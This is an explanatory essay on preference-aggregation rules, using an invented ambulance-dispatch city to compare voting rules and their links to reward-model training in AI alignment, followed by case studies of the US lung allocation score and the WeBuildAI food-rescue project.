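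Missing groups are harder to notice because their absence can make a population seem more united. Suppose the dispatch city surveys all 100 residents, and 32 people reply from the centre, 21 from the outer districts and 5 from the poorer ones. A beats B by 37 to 21 and C by 32 to 26, so A is the clear winner, although a full count would have produced a cycle. The city could discover the problem by comparing the replies with the population. It could then count each reply from the poorer districts five times, but this works only if those five people are typical of their neighbours, and weighting can't help if nobody from a group replies.

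Even complete and honest answers may depend on the survey's format. If residents name only their favourite objective, A comes first with 40 votes. If they rate all three, B has the highest average. Both results are valid because the two formats collect different information. People may also put less thought into a survey when they have no reason to care whether its results are accurate. Before choosing a method for combining the answers, the city can survey the same small group twice, several weeks apart, using a different format each time. If people contradict themselves, they may need more information or time for discussion before the city treats their answers as settled preferences.

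## Choosing the rule that combines the preferences

Suppose the dispatch city has given standing to all 100 residents, and each has honestly ranked and scored the three objectives. The council still needs a rule that turns their answers into one objective. The table applies six common rules to the same answers.

| Rule | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (first choices) | 40 | 35 | 25 | A |
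| Borda count (points for rank) | 105 | 110 | 85 | B |
| Utilitarian sum | 585 | 720 | 620 | B |
| Nash product (as an average per resident) | 3.9 | 6.1 | 5.8 | B |
| Utility of the worst-off group | 1 | 2 | 4 | C |
| Maximal lottery | 50% | 20% | 30% | A random draw |

### What each rule favours

Plurality counts only first choices, which favours an option with one large block of supporters. A wins with 40 votes, although 60 residents prefer C to A.

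The Borda count uses the whole ranking. Each resident gives 2 points to her first choice, 1 to her second and none to her last, so an option earns a point each time a resident prefers it to another option. B gets 70 points from the outer districts and 40 from the centre, where it comes second. This rule favours options that many people find acceptable. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic criticism that the rule can put a bland option ahead of one that some people love and others hate.

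The utilitarian sum also gives B, provided that everyone's scores are on the same scale and count equally. The Nash product multiplies the residents' scores instead of adding them:

$$W_{\text{Nash}}(x) = \prod_i u_i(x)$$

The table gives the hundredth root of this number, which is the geometric mean of the scores. Raising one person's score from 1 to 2 doubles the product, and so does raising it from 5 to 10, so an extra point increases the product more when it goes to someone with a low score. A does badly because it gives each outer resident a score of only 1.

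Changing one group's unit doesn't affect which option has the highest product. Letting the poorer districts score from 0 to 20, which gave C the highest sum, would multiply every product by the same factor, so B would still win. But the winner under the product rule depends on where the scale starts. Suppose the old ambulance service, worth 1 point to everyone, will continue if the residents can't agree, and the council multiplies only the gains above it. The averages are then 4.70 for B and 4.72 for C, so C narrowly wins. Subtracting a point from every score would not change the order of the sums.

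Maximising the utility of the worst-off group again leads to C. The size of the group makes no difference, so C would win even if only one person lived in the poorer districts.

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, point out that the sum, the product and the worst-off rule belong to a single family. In its usual form, the family is

$$W_\alpha(x) = \sum_i \frac{u_i(x)^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} \quad (\alpha \neq 1), \qquad W_1(x) = \sum_i \log u_i(x)$$

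The number $\alpha$ sets how much extra weight goes to people who are badly off. A value of 0 gives the sum, 1 gives the same ranking as the product, and very large values approach the worst-off rule. In the dispatch city, B wins until $\alpha$ reaches about 1.3 and C wins above that, so A never wins. If the council trusts the scores, its choice is therefore between B and C and depends on how much priority the worst-off should have.

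A maximal lottery picks the winner at random, with each option's chance set so that no option has a positive expected majority margin against the lottery. Here the margins are 30 votes for A over B, 50 for B over C and 20 for C over A. When three options form a cycle, each one's chance is proportional to the margin between the other two, so A, B and C have chances of 50, 20 and 30 per cent. Against B, for example, the lottery gains $0.5 \times 30 = 15$ votes from drawing A and loses $0.3 \times 50 = 15$ from drawing C. If one option beat all the others, it would win for certain.

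Before the draw, the centre can expect a score of 7.8, the outer districts 4.3 and the poorer districts 6.4. Even the lowest is above the 4 that C guarantees. But the city must keep whichever objective it draws, and it has a 50% chance of drawing A, which the outer districts score at 1.

### Which compromise people prefer

Moore and colleagues tested whether people prefer the sum or the Nash product. Participants imagined that a local health department had asked them about three proposals that would help three equal groups by different amounts. In one scenario, a proposal would save two groups $101 per medical visit and the third group $1, while another would save every group $51. The uneven proposal has the higher sum (203 to 153), but the even one has the higher product (132,651 to 10,201). Participants chose the "best compromise", with or without charts for comparing the numbers, and each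 of the four conditions had 102 people. When the two rules led to different choices, people strongly preferred the proposal with the higher product.

The word "compromise" may have encouraged people to choose a middle course, and asking for the best policy might have produced a different result. The even proposal is also the best one for the worst-off group, so this scenario alone can't show that people were thinking of anything like a product. Moore and colleagues included other scenarios that could distinguish between the rules. They also cite earlier experiments in which people preferred maximising the total to maximising the position of the worst-off. Together, the evidence suggests that many people want some protection for those who would get least, but only if it doesn't reduce the total too much.

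The sum and the product usually lead to the same choice. When Moore and colleagues limited the benefits to 1, 51 or 101, the two rules gave different results in only 162 of 19,657 possible scenarios. With benefits drawn at random from 1 to 101, the results differed in about 17% of scenarios. Both rules select B in the dispatch city, so the experiments give the council no reason to change its mind. Moore and colleagues also found that language models' choices differed from people's in important ways, which is a reason not to let a model pick the compromise.

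### Training a reward model is a Borda count

When developers fit a reward model to conflicting choices, the rule they apply is essentially the Borda count. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the Bradley–Terry model as the canonical basis for reward models. Let $P(x \succ y)$ be the share of people who prefer $x$ to $y$. Suppose that developers compare every pair equally often and can give each option any score $r(x)$. Training then looks for the scores that minimise the loss

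$$L(r) = -\sum_{x \neq y} P(x \succ y)\, \log \sigma\big(r(x) - r(y)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

The loss is high when the scores make common choices look unlikely. At the minimum, a small change in any one score has no effect on the loss, so the derivative with respect to each $r(x)$ is zero. This gives

$$\sum_{y \neq x} P(x \succ y) = \sum_{y \neq x} \sigma\big(r(x) - r(y)\big)$$

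The left side is the Borda score of $x$ divided by the number of people. Adding $\sigma(0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$ to both sides turns the right side into $f(r(x))$, where $f(t) = \sum_y \sigma(t - r(y))$ sums over all the options. Because $f$ is the same for every option and always increases with $t$, an option with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

Ernst Zermelo published the central equation in a 1929 paper on ranking tournament results. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) applied the result to AI training with "hidden context", meaning facts that affect people's choices but are missing from the data, such as who made each choice.

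In the dispatch city, the fitted scores are about 0.07 for A, 0.13 for B and −0.20 for C. They imply that 57% of residents prefer A to C, but only 40% do. The model gets this wrong because no set of scores can represent a majority cycle.

Further training can magnify small differences between the scores. If a language model starts out equally likely to give each of three answers, training with a penalty for drift multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{k r}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here $r$ is the answer's score, and $k$ is larger when the penalty is weaker. With the city's scores and $k = 10$, the model would give answer B 65% of the time, A 33% and C 2%. With $k = 50$, it would give B about 97% of the time, although 65 of the 100 residents prefer A to B.

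Halpern and colleagues report that many developers replace the individual choices in each comparison with the majority's choice before training. Every $P(x \succ y)$ is then 1 or 0, and the left side of the equation is the number of other options $x$ beats. Ranking options by this number is the Copeland rule. A majority of 51% has the same effect as one of 99%. In the dispatch city, each of the three objectives beats one other, so they tie.

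### Near-duplicates

Adding an option that is almost identical to an existing one can change the winner of a Borda count. Suppose somebody proposes A′, which is A with a slightly worse map, and every resident ranks it just below A. With four options, first place is worth 3 points. A now wins with 205 points, while B and C have 145 each and A′ has 105, although nobody has changed their mind about the original three objectives. A gains a point from all 100 residents because they all rank it above A′, but B gains a point only from the 35 who rank it above A′.

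This is a practical problem for language models, which can phrase one answer in many ways. If a developer samples five versions of one answer and one version of another, the imbalance may change which answer gets the higher reward. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that standard training has this weakness and proposes a weighted loss to fix it. Each response's weight is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the sample. The loss for each comparison is multiplied by the weights of both responses, so responses with close neighbours in the sample count for less.

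In the city, A and A′ would each get a weight of one-sixth, and B and C one-third each. The table gives each option's chance of being preferred to an opponent drawn at random with the relevant weights, and training ranks the options by this chance. An option matched against itself counts as a tie. The table assumes that residents find A and A′ so similar that half choose one and half choose the other.

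| Options and weights | A | A′ | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original three, equal weights | 51.7% | – | 53.3% | 45.0% |
| With A′ added, equal weights | 51.3% | 51.3% | 48.8% | 48.8% |
| With A′ added, weighted loss | 51.7% | 51.7% | 53.3% | 45.0% |

The weights restore B's win. But the proof assumes that people's choices change gradually as responses become more alike, so two nearly identical responses must split the vote nearly evenly. If all 100 residents notice the worse map and choose A over A′, A's chance rises to 60% even with the weights, and A wins. The city would do better to remove A′ by hand. Developers also have to decide how to measure similarity. A computer may rate two medical answers as almost identical when they differ only in the word "not", but those answers should not share a weight.

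Near-duplicates have the opposite effect under plurality because they split the vote. If half of the centre's residents preferred A′, A and A′ would get 20 votes each and B would win with 35. The sum, the Nash product and the worst-off rule score each option separately, so adding a worse copy of A doesn't change which of the original objectives comes first. Exact copies don't affect a maximal lottery either, but Halpern and colleagues note that approximate copies can change it.

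### Reversing a unanimous preference

The Borda count meets the unanimity condition, since an option that everyone prefers to another always gets more points. Bradley–Terry training also meets it when every response can have its own score. In practice, a reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared, so it calculates each score from features of the response, using the same weights for every response. Training can then violate the unanimity condition.

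Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved this for linear reward models, whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features. Their example starts with three responses that have features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Suppose two-thirds of the annotators value both features equally, so they rank the responses in that order. The rest dislike the first feature and ignore the second, so they rank the responses in reverse. The best fit gives the first feature a weight of about 0.47 and the second zero.

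Everyone would prefer a near-copy of the third response, with features (−0.01, 0.02), to the original. For the first group its features add up to 0.01, and for the second group it has slightly less of the feature they dislike. Yet the reward model gives the copy a lower score, because only the first feature has any weight. Ge and colleagues add such copies of all three responses, which keeps the comparisons in balance, and show that the fit hardly changes if the copies are close enough. The theorem covers a wide range of losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) found an incorrect value in the proof, but say the corrected proof still establishes the result.

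Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that disagreement between annotators limits the size of the weights, because a large difference between two scores conflicts with the choices of one side or the other. Within this limit, training mostly fits comparisons that are common or between very different responses, so a small difference that everyone agrees on may get the wrong sign.

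More flexible reward models do not necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail for polynomial reward models of any fixed degree and for some small neural networks. They also show that unanimity can be guaranteed for linear models in an idealised case, where the differences between compared responses are equal in size and equally common in every direction. This suggests that developers could reduce the problem by choosing comparisons more carefully.

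Another solution is to change the rule. Ge and colleagues designed one that fills the ranking from the top in Copeland order, skipping any response whose placement would violate unanimity or create a ranking that no linear model could produce. Nasipuri and colleagues instead allow a small adjustment to each response's score, and find the smallest total adjustment that satisfies unanimity and as many majority preferences as possible. New responses have no adjustment, so they also developed a method that reduces the linear model's own violations. On one dataset of real preferences, this method produced about 16% fewer violations than ordinary training.

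These theorems show that reversals can happen, but not how often. Large groups of annotators are rarely unanimous, and the score difference in the example is tiny. The result matters more when the "voters" are a few principles, which is how Hollender and Kraiczy interpret the model. A response could then be more helpful and less toxic than another and still get a lower reward.

### How much average utility a rule can lose

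Even a perfectly fitted reward model can miss the option with the highest average utility, because comparisons give limited information about how strongly people feel. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a person chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x) - u(y)))$. When $\beta$ is high, people nearly always choose the option they prefer, even if the difference is small. The distortion of a rule is the worst-case ratio

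$$\frac{\text{highest average utility available}}{\text{average utility of the rule's result}}$$

over all possible populations, given unlimited data. A distortion of 2 means that the rule might achieve only half of the best possible average. The bounds depend on the quantity

$$D(\beta) = \frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

If each person makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below $D(\beta)$ for every number of options. Maximal lotteries achieve exactly this bound. Bradley–Terry training has a distortion of at most $D(\beta)^2$. For large $\beta$, its distortion is at least about $\beta$, which is roughly twice the best possible.

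| $\beta$ | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 | Distortion of maximal lotteries | Upper bound for Bradley–Terry training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Some loss is unavoidable, as an example with $\beta = 5$ shows. Suppose 1% of people get a utility of 1 from option $a$ and nothing from any other option. The other 99% get nothing from $a$ and about 0.004 from each other option. The minority nearly always chooses $a$, while the majority chooses against it only slightly more often than not, so the effects cancel out and every comparison splits 50–50. The data therefore cannot show which option is $a$, even though its average utility of 0.010 is about 2.5 times that of any other option. If there are many options, a rule that has to guess will almost always choose a worse one.

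The gap between the methods widens when developers keep a language model close to its starting point, as they usually do. Gölz and colleagues describe a case with three responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$. Most people like $c$ best, but the model hardly ever produces it and can't move far enough from its starting point to change that, so the choice is effectively between $a$ and $b$. Most of the comparisons involve $c$, and a tiny minority that loves $b$ makes it beat $c$ slightly more often than $a$ does. The reward model therefore scores $b$ above $a$, although $a$ has a much higher average utility. In such cases, the distortion of reward-model training can grow exponentially with $\beta$.

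Nash learning from human feedback avoids this by not using a reward model. It trains the language model to give answers that people prefer, on average, to those of any other model allowed to drift equally far. Without a limit on drift, its target is a maximal lottery. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) develops this connection. Even with the limit, the distortion of Nash learning stays at $D(\beta)$. The exponential result for reward models depends on developers comparing responses in very different proportions from those the model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the proportions match.

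A rule with a better worst-case bound can still do worse for a particular population. In the dispatch city, a Borda count chooses B, which has the highest average score, 7.2, while the maximal lottery has an expected average of 6.2. A developer who knows nothing about the users has good reason to want the better guarantee, but a council that already has everyone's scores does not need it.

### Gaining by misreporting

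All these calculations assume that people answer honestly, but voting rules can't generally ensure this. If a rule always chooses one winner from people's rankings, and at least three options can win, then someone can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their ranking, unless the rule is a dictatorship, where one person's ranking always decides the winner. Allan Gibbard proved this in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975.

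Under the Borda count, the poorer districts can gain by misreporting. Their true ranking is C, A, B, and B wins if they report it truthfully. If all 25 residents put A first and C second, A's total rises to 130 and C's falls to 60, while B stays at 110. A wins, and their utility rises from 2 to 6. A would win even if only six of them misreported. Reward-model training ranks options in the same way, so annotators with a stake in the result could also gain by misreporting.

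Adding up scores is no safer from misreporting. If the central residents give A a 10 and both other objectives a 0, the totals become 585 for A, 400 for B and 460 for C, and A wins. But misreporting can backfire. If all 40 central residents put B last in the Borda count, C wins with 125 points, which is their worst result. A group needs to know roughly how others will vote to misreport successfully, so publishing running totals would make manipulation easier.

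In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study two ways to remove the incentive to misreport. One is random dictatorship, in which the city draws a resident by lot and adopts her favourite. A, B and C would have a 40%, 35% and 25% chance of being adopted, respectively. Nobody can gain by lying, because a resident's answer matters only if the city draws her name. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply because the rule leaves the result to chance.

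Their other method is to vote separately on each decision the system will face. Each vote is between two options and records only which one a person prefers, so exaggerating doesn't help. The proof assumes that a person's total utility is the sum of her utilities from the separate decisions, and that the options in one decision do not depend on the others. The method could suit a chatbot that answers unrelated questions. It suits ambulance dispatch less well, because sending an ambulance to the centre now may leave none for an outer district ten minutes later.

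Developers can also accept some manipulation and try to measure it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes training methods that estimate the most a person could gain by misreporting their preferences and penalise systems where that gain is large. The estimate may be too low, because a computer search may not find the most advantageous misreport.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also show how to maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group. If the dispatch city required every group to score at least 2, B would win because it has the highest total of the objectives that meet this minimum. A minimum of 3 would leave only C. The council may find a minimum score easier to explain to residents than a value of $\alpha$, but the choice of minimum can decide the result just as much.

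### Not combining the preferences

Sometimes people can each have what they prefer. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give the example of two equally common types of user who prefer different responses. Each type gets a utility of 1 from its favourite response and 0 from the other. Giving everyone the same response, or the same random mixture of the two, produces an average utility of 0.5. If the system can tell the types apart and give each its favourite, the average is 1.

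Developers can train a separate reward model for each group of annotators. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that doesn't require identifying the groups first. It fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the share of people who preferred each response. For the dispatch city, three models with weights of 40, 35 and 25% would reproduce every pairwise vote exactly, including the cycle that a single model gets wrong. A chatbot could then show a range of answers, choose the model that best matches a user's stated preferences, or pick a model at random each time.

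But a user may belong to several groups, such as nurses, parents and Catholics, and each group may favour a different answer. Training a model for every combination of $K$ groups could require $2^K$ models, with little data for each. Brodkey and colleagues instead train one system that takes a user's groups into account. From one comparison per user, it can match the best possible distortion bound for every group at once. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite, and the limits on drift allow the system to give it, the distortion for that group approaches 1.

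They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training and separate ratings to measure the results. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Coffee is an easy case, since one person's cup does not affect anyone else's. The method also needs developers to name the groups in advance and know who belongs to them. If group membership does not predict what people want, the method cannot improve on the general bound.

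Full personalisation learns a separate reward for each user, usually by adjusting a shared model with a few of that person's choices. Halpern and colleagues warn that this can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. It also counts only the user's preferences, even when the reply affects someone else. For example, a user may want help writing a convincing false rumour that could harm a neighbour.

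None of these methods can settle the dispute over the ambulances, because all three groups share one fleet. If the city gave each area its own ambulances, it would still have to decide how many each area gets. A donated kidney raises the same problem, because it can go to only one patient. Such decisions need a rule, and the table compares the main candidates.

| Rule | Result in the dispatch city | Information it needs | Main strength | Main weakness |
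|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A | First choices | Easy to run and explain | Similar options split the vote |
| Borda count, or Bradley–Terry training | B | Rankings or pairwise choices | Favours widely acceptable options | Near-duplicates can change the winner; limited features can reverse a unanimous preference |
| Copeland rule | Three-way tie | The majority's choice in each pair | An option that beats all others wins | Ignores the size of majorities |
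| Utilitarian sum | B | Scores on a shared scale | Highest average utility | Rewards exaggeration; can leave a small group badly off |
| Nash product | B | Scores with a meaningful zero | Changing a group's unit has no effect | Moving the zero can change the winner |
| Worst-off rule | C | Comparable levels of utility | Protects whoever has least | Ignores how many people gain or lose |
| Maximal lottery | A 50%, B 20%, C 30% | Majority margins | Lowest possible distortion with one comparison per person | May draw an option that is very bad for one group |
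| Random dictatorship | A 40%, B 35%, C 25% | First choices | Nobody gains by misreporting | May draw an option that most people oppose |

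## Allocation formulas set with the people they affect

Institutions that allocate scarce goods have to choose a rule and defend it in public. The US transplant network scored the claims of people who need a lung, a food charity in Pittsburgh scored those of the organisations it supplies, and Boston's school district scored competing school timetables.

| | US lung allocation score | Food rescue in Pittsburgh | School start times in Boston |
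|---|---|---|---|
| What the formula decides | Who gets the first offer of a donor lung | Which organisation gets a food donation | When each school starts |
| Who had a say | Transplant professionals, patients and the public | Staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations | Families and school staff |
| How they gave their views | Comparing criteria in pairs; public comment | Comparing possible recipients in pairs | Surveys and meetings |
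| Who fixed the final weights | The network's Board | The participants | School officials |
| What the public could see | Every weight and formula | The method and results, in a research paper | The priorities, then each school's new time |
| What happened | Revisions in 2023 and 2026 | Better results in a test on past donations | Withdrawal after about two weeks |

### Weighting the lung score by pairwise comparison

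The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the order in which patients in the United States are offered donated organs. Until November 2017, donor lungs went first to patients in the local area. ConsultantLive's *Lung transplant waitlist outcomes improved after 2023 allocation system change* reports that the area grew to 250 nautical miles after a lawsuit. That still left a hard boundary, so a patient 251 miles away could be passed over for a much healthier patient 249 miles away. OPTN (2020) planned to replace such boundaries with a single score covering all of a candidate's characteristics.

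The score has six criteria: how urgently the candidate needs a transplant, how long she is likely to live after it, how hard it is to find her a compatible donor, whether she is a child, whether she has donated an organ, and how easily the lung can reach her. Federal law and regulations limited which criteria the network could use, but it still had to decide how much weight to give each.

It turned to the analytic hierarchy process, a method that Thomas Saaty set out in a 1980 book. Participants look at two criteria at a time and say which matters more, and by how much. Let $a_{ij}$ be the number of times more important that someone considers criterion $i$ than criterion $j$. With $n$ criteria, a simple way to calculate the weights is

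$$w_i = \frac{\left(\prod_j a_{ij}\right)^{1/n}}{\sum_k \left(\prod_j a_{kj}\right)^{1/n}}$$

Suppose a participant considers urgency twice as important as survival after the transplant, and survival three times as important as a short journey. If she also considers urgency six times as important as a short journey, her answers are consistent and give weights of 60%, 30% and 10%. If she says four times, her answers conflict, and the formula produces a compromise of 56%, 32% and 12%. Six criteria require 15 such comparisons.

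A criterion's importance has no clear meaning without a range of values. Distance may seem unimportant to someone comparing 50 miles with 100, but not to someone comparing 50 with 3,000. The weights therefore determine little until someone has also chosen a rating scale for each criterion, which converts a candidate's distance or life expectancy into points.

OPTN (2020) invited the transplant community to do the exercise between 4 August and 1 October 2020, during a public comment period. Alcorn reports that hundreds of people took part. They were volunteers with an interest in transplants, not a sample of everyone who might one day need a lung.

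The network also worked out the priorities implicit in its old policy. UNOS, the non-profit that ran the network under a federal contract, fitted a mathematical model to thousands of match runs, the ranked lists of candidates for a donor's organs. The lung committee, a group of specialists and community representatives, could then compare the existing policy's weights with the community's and its own. OPTN (2020) noted a large gap between the role of proximity in the old policy and the priority it might have under the pairwise results. The committee arranged to repeat the exercise on 23 October.

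OPTN (2021) gives the committee's final pairwise weights and four alternatives that the committee sent to the national transplant registry for simulation. The table compares them with the weights the network later adopted.

| Criterion | Committee's pairwise result | Range in the four simulations | Adopted weight, 2023 | Weight since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival on the waiting list (urgency) | 29% | 14–28% | 25% | 23.6% |
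| Survival after the transplant | 13% | 14–21% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Biology (blood type, antibodies and height) | 17% | 11–40% | 15% | 14.2% |
| Being a child | 31% | 20–31% | 20% | 18.9% |
| Having donated an organ | 4% | 1–4% | 5% | 4.7% |
| Placement efficiency (distance) | 6% | 6–40% | 10% | 15% |

The adopted policy differs widely from the pairwise result. It gives survival after the transplant nearly twice the weight it had in that result, and being a child about two-thirds. Valapour and colleagues report that the committee wanted further analysis before it settled the weights. They describe the score as adjustable, so that it can reflect the "contemporary and collective ethos" of the lung transplant community. That description is generous, given how much the weights differ from what even the committee said it valued. But the committee had a good reason not to treat the exercise as binding,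 because people who compare abstract criteria can't see which patients will die as a result, and a simulation can at least estimate this.

The proposal reached the Board in a briefing paper from OPTN (2021) that December, after another round of public comment. AOPO, which represents the organisations that recover organs from donors, called it groundbreaking. The score came into use in March 2023. Alcorn reported that early modelling had predicted over a third fewer deaths on the waiting list.

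### The correction for blood type

The score needed its first correction within seven months because it gave patients with blood type O too few points to offset their disadvantage in finding a match. These patients can generally accept lungs only from type O donors, but they compete for those lungs with everyone else, because type O lungs are compatible with all blood types.

On 27 September 2023 the network introduced a new blood type scale that gave type O candidates the full 5 points, type B 2.24, type A 0.30 and type AB none. Nicholas Wood, in a public comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, attributes the change to errors in the simulations behind the original policy. He says the rules were changed less than three months after the errors were discovered, including a shortened public comment period.

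Giving blood type a 5% weight did not guarantee type O patients fair access, because the effect depended on how the scale divided those points. A stakeholder who checked only the published weights would have missed the problem.

The correction didn't fully solve the problem either. In October 2025, the committee met to plan a response to continuing concerns about type O candidates (OPTN, 2025). *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a review from February 2026, found higher transplant rates and fewer deaths on the waiting list in early studies of the score, but a persistent gap for type O candidates. Other practices changed over the same years, so the score may not account for all of the improvement.

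### Five more points for distance

By then, the organisations that recover organs were also skipping candidates, although they are supposed to offer each organ in the order of the match run. About 15% of lungs were allocated out of order in 2024, according to a representative of the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network.

HRSA connected this with the new score. OPTN (2025) reports that the first 25 places on a typical list included candidates from about 8 transplant programmes before 2023 and about 15 afterwards. Each programme needs time to consider an offer, and a committee member representing these organisations said that reaching the twentieth place could take more than 11 hours. According to HRSA, staff facing such a list might go straight to a hospital likely to accept. One remedy was to give more points for short distances,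 so that fewer programmes would appear near the top.

The committee doubted both the explanation and the remedy. Most of the skipping happened early in the list, when staff had contacted few hospitals, and skipping was already becoming less common. The committee opposed any change expected to increase deaths on the waiting list. It preferred faster offers, closer monitoring of the organisations that skipped patients most often, and efficiency measures that the Board had approved but not yet introduced.

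OPTN (2025) summarises simulations of three new distance scales. The Board later chose one of them, with a weight of 15%. In the simulations, it shortened the median journey by about 100 nautical miles and reduced the number of programmes in the first 25 places from 16 to 14. Deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, but within the margin of error. Children would get slightly fewer transplants, and the shortest candidates might too. The simulations could not show whether staff who skipped patients when a list had 16 programmes would stop if it had 14.

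On 17 November 2025, 12 committee members recommended keeping the existing score while they monitored the trend. When the vice chair asked which option they would choose if the Board insisted on a change, nine chose this option and three abstained. Three days later, the Board adopted the option as an emergency measure by 30 votes to 2 (OPTN, 2025). It took effect on 7 May 2026.

OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the old and new formulas, so anyone can work out how the change affects any two candidates. Ana and Ben are invented adults. Ana has type O blood and can expect to live for half of the coming year without a transplant, and for three of the five years after one. Ben has type A blood and can expect to live for 292 days of the coming year without a transplant, and for four of the five years after one. Their height and antibody results are the same, so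 the example leaves out the points for those, and neither has donated an organ. A lung becomes available 800 nautical miles from Ana's hospital and 45 from Ben's.

Under the 2023 weights, a candidate who can expect to live $d$ of the next 365 days without a transplant gets

$$25 \times \frac{25^{\,1-d/365} - 1}{24}$$

points for urgency. Ana gets 4.2 and Ben 0.9. The curve is steep, and only someone with no time left would get all 25. Points for survival after the transplant rise in proportion to the years expected, giving Ana 15 and Ben 20.

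| Points | Ana, 2023 weights | Ben, 2023 weights | Ana, since May 2026 | Ben, since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival on the waiting list | 4.2 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Survival after the transplant | 15.0 | 20.0 | 14.2 | 18.9 |
| Blood type | 5.0 | 0.3 | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| Distance | 7.7 | 10.0 | 6.8 | 14.7 |
| Total | 31.9 | 31.2 | 29.6 | 34.8 |

Ana would have received the first offer under the old rules, but Ben receives it now. Raising the weight of distance to 15% would have reversed the order even with the old distance scales, putting Ben ahead by 35.0 to 34.4. Most of his final lead comes from the new scale, which falls steeply between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles. The committee's pairwise weights would have favoured Ana much more strongly, by 22.9 to 17.8, with the 2023 scales and a third of the biology points given to blood type.

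HRSA has a serious case, because a high place on a list does not help a patient if staff ignore the list, and patients who are skipped have no published reason to examine. But the remedy lowers the priority of some patients to change the behaviour of the organisations that broke the rules. Those patients did not cause the problem, and some, such as people with type O blood, need a wide search to find a lung at all. RT Magazine reports a study that modelled the change and found that it would affect nearly 24% of the highest-priority candidates, with type O patients losing more priority.

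The procedure also attracted criticism. OPTN (2026) announced a public comment period from 20 May to 3 July, after the new weights had taken effect. In *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026), the Lung Transplant Foundation objected that the Board had overridden its experts and given no clinical evidence for emergency action. Wood pointed out that the "emergency" change took almost six months to introduce, about twice as long as the 2023 correction, which included prior public comment. His objection is hard to answer, since the delay left time to consult people first.

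The network could not yet show the public whether the change was working. OPTN (2026) reports that in June staff were still developing a public dashboard that would show skipped patients separately for each organ. The new weights expire in May 2027, 12 months after taking effect, unless the Board adopts them permanently, amends them or replaces them.

### WeBuildAI: voting through models

The lung committee began with abstract criteria and worked towards cases, whereas Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, did the reverse with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that collects surplus food from shops and other donors. For each donation, a dispatcher chooses an organisation to receive it and finds a volunteer to deliver it. A nearby organisation is convenient for the volunteer, but one further away may serve poorer people or have waited longer for a delivery.

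Lee and colleagues gave a say to the charity's staff, donors and volunteers, and to the organisations that received the food. The people who ate the food were not a separate group, so the recipient organisations had to represent them.

Participants looked at pairs of possible recipients and chose which should get a donation. The descriptions included travel time, local poverty, access to food, the size of the organisation and how recently it had received a delivery. The researchers used these choices to train a model of each person's preferences. Participants could also write their own scoring rule. They then compared the two, and most chose the trained model as the one that represented them better.

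This method has people choose between recipients rather than say how important distance is in general. Someone who chooses a shelter 30 minutes away over a pantry 10 minutes away reveals something about a specific trade-off, even if she could not put a number on it. But the model can use only the facts in the descriptions, so a volunteer who knows that a shelter has no refrigerator cannot express this if the descriptions leave out refrigerators.

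For each new donation, every participant's model ranks the eligible organisations, and a Borda count combines the rankings. The models stand in for the participants, who could not vote dozens of times a day. The Borda count suits imperfect models because random errors in the predicted preferences are unlikely to change its result, as Anson Kahng and colleagues proved in 2019. This is not true of rules that follow pairwise majorities.

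The participants also decided how much each group's vote should count. Averaging their answers gave the staff 46% of the vote, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%.

| Group | Share of the vote | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46% | Nearby pantry, distant shelter, community centre |
| Recipient organisations | 24% | Distant shelter, community centre, nearby pantry |
| Volunteers | 19% | Nearby pantry, distant shelter, community centre |
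| Donors | 11% | Distant shelter, nearby pantry, community centre |

The pantry gets the food with 141 points, against 135 for the shelter and 24 for the community centre. If each group had a quarter of the vote, the shelter would win by 150 to 125. Participants may have had good reasons to favour the staff, who know the whole operation, but their weighting also gave the most influence to the people who already made the decisions.

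Lee and colleagues tested the resulting algorithm by replaying past donations. It sent more food to organisations in poorer areas than the staff had, without making journeys noticeably longer. According to *WeBuildAI*, participants felt confident that their models represented their beliefs, and the process made the procedure fairer and improved the distribution of food. It also exposed inconsistencies in how the charity's staff had made decisions.

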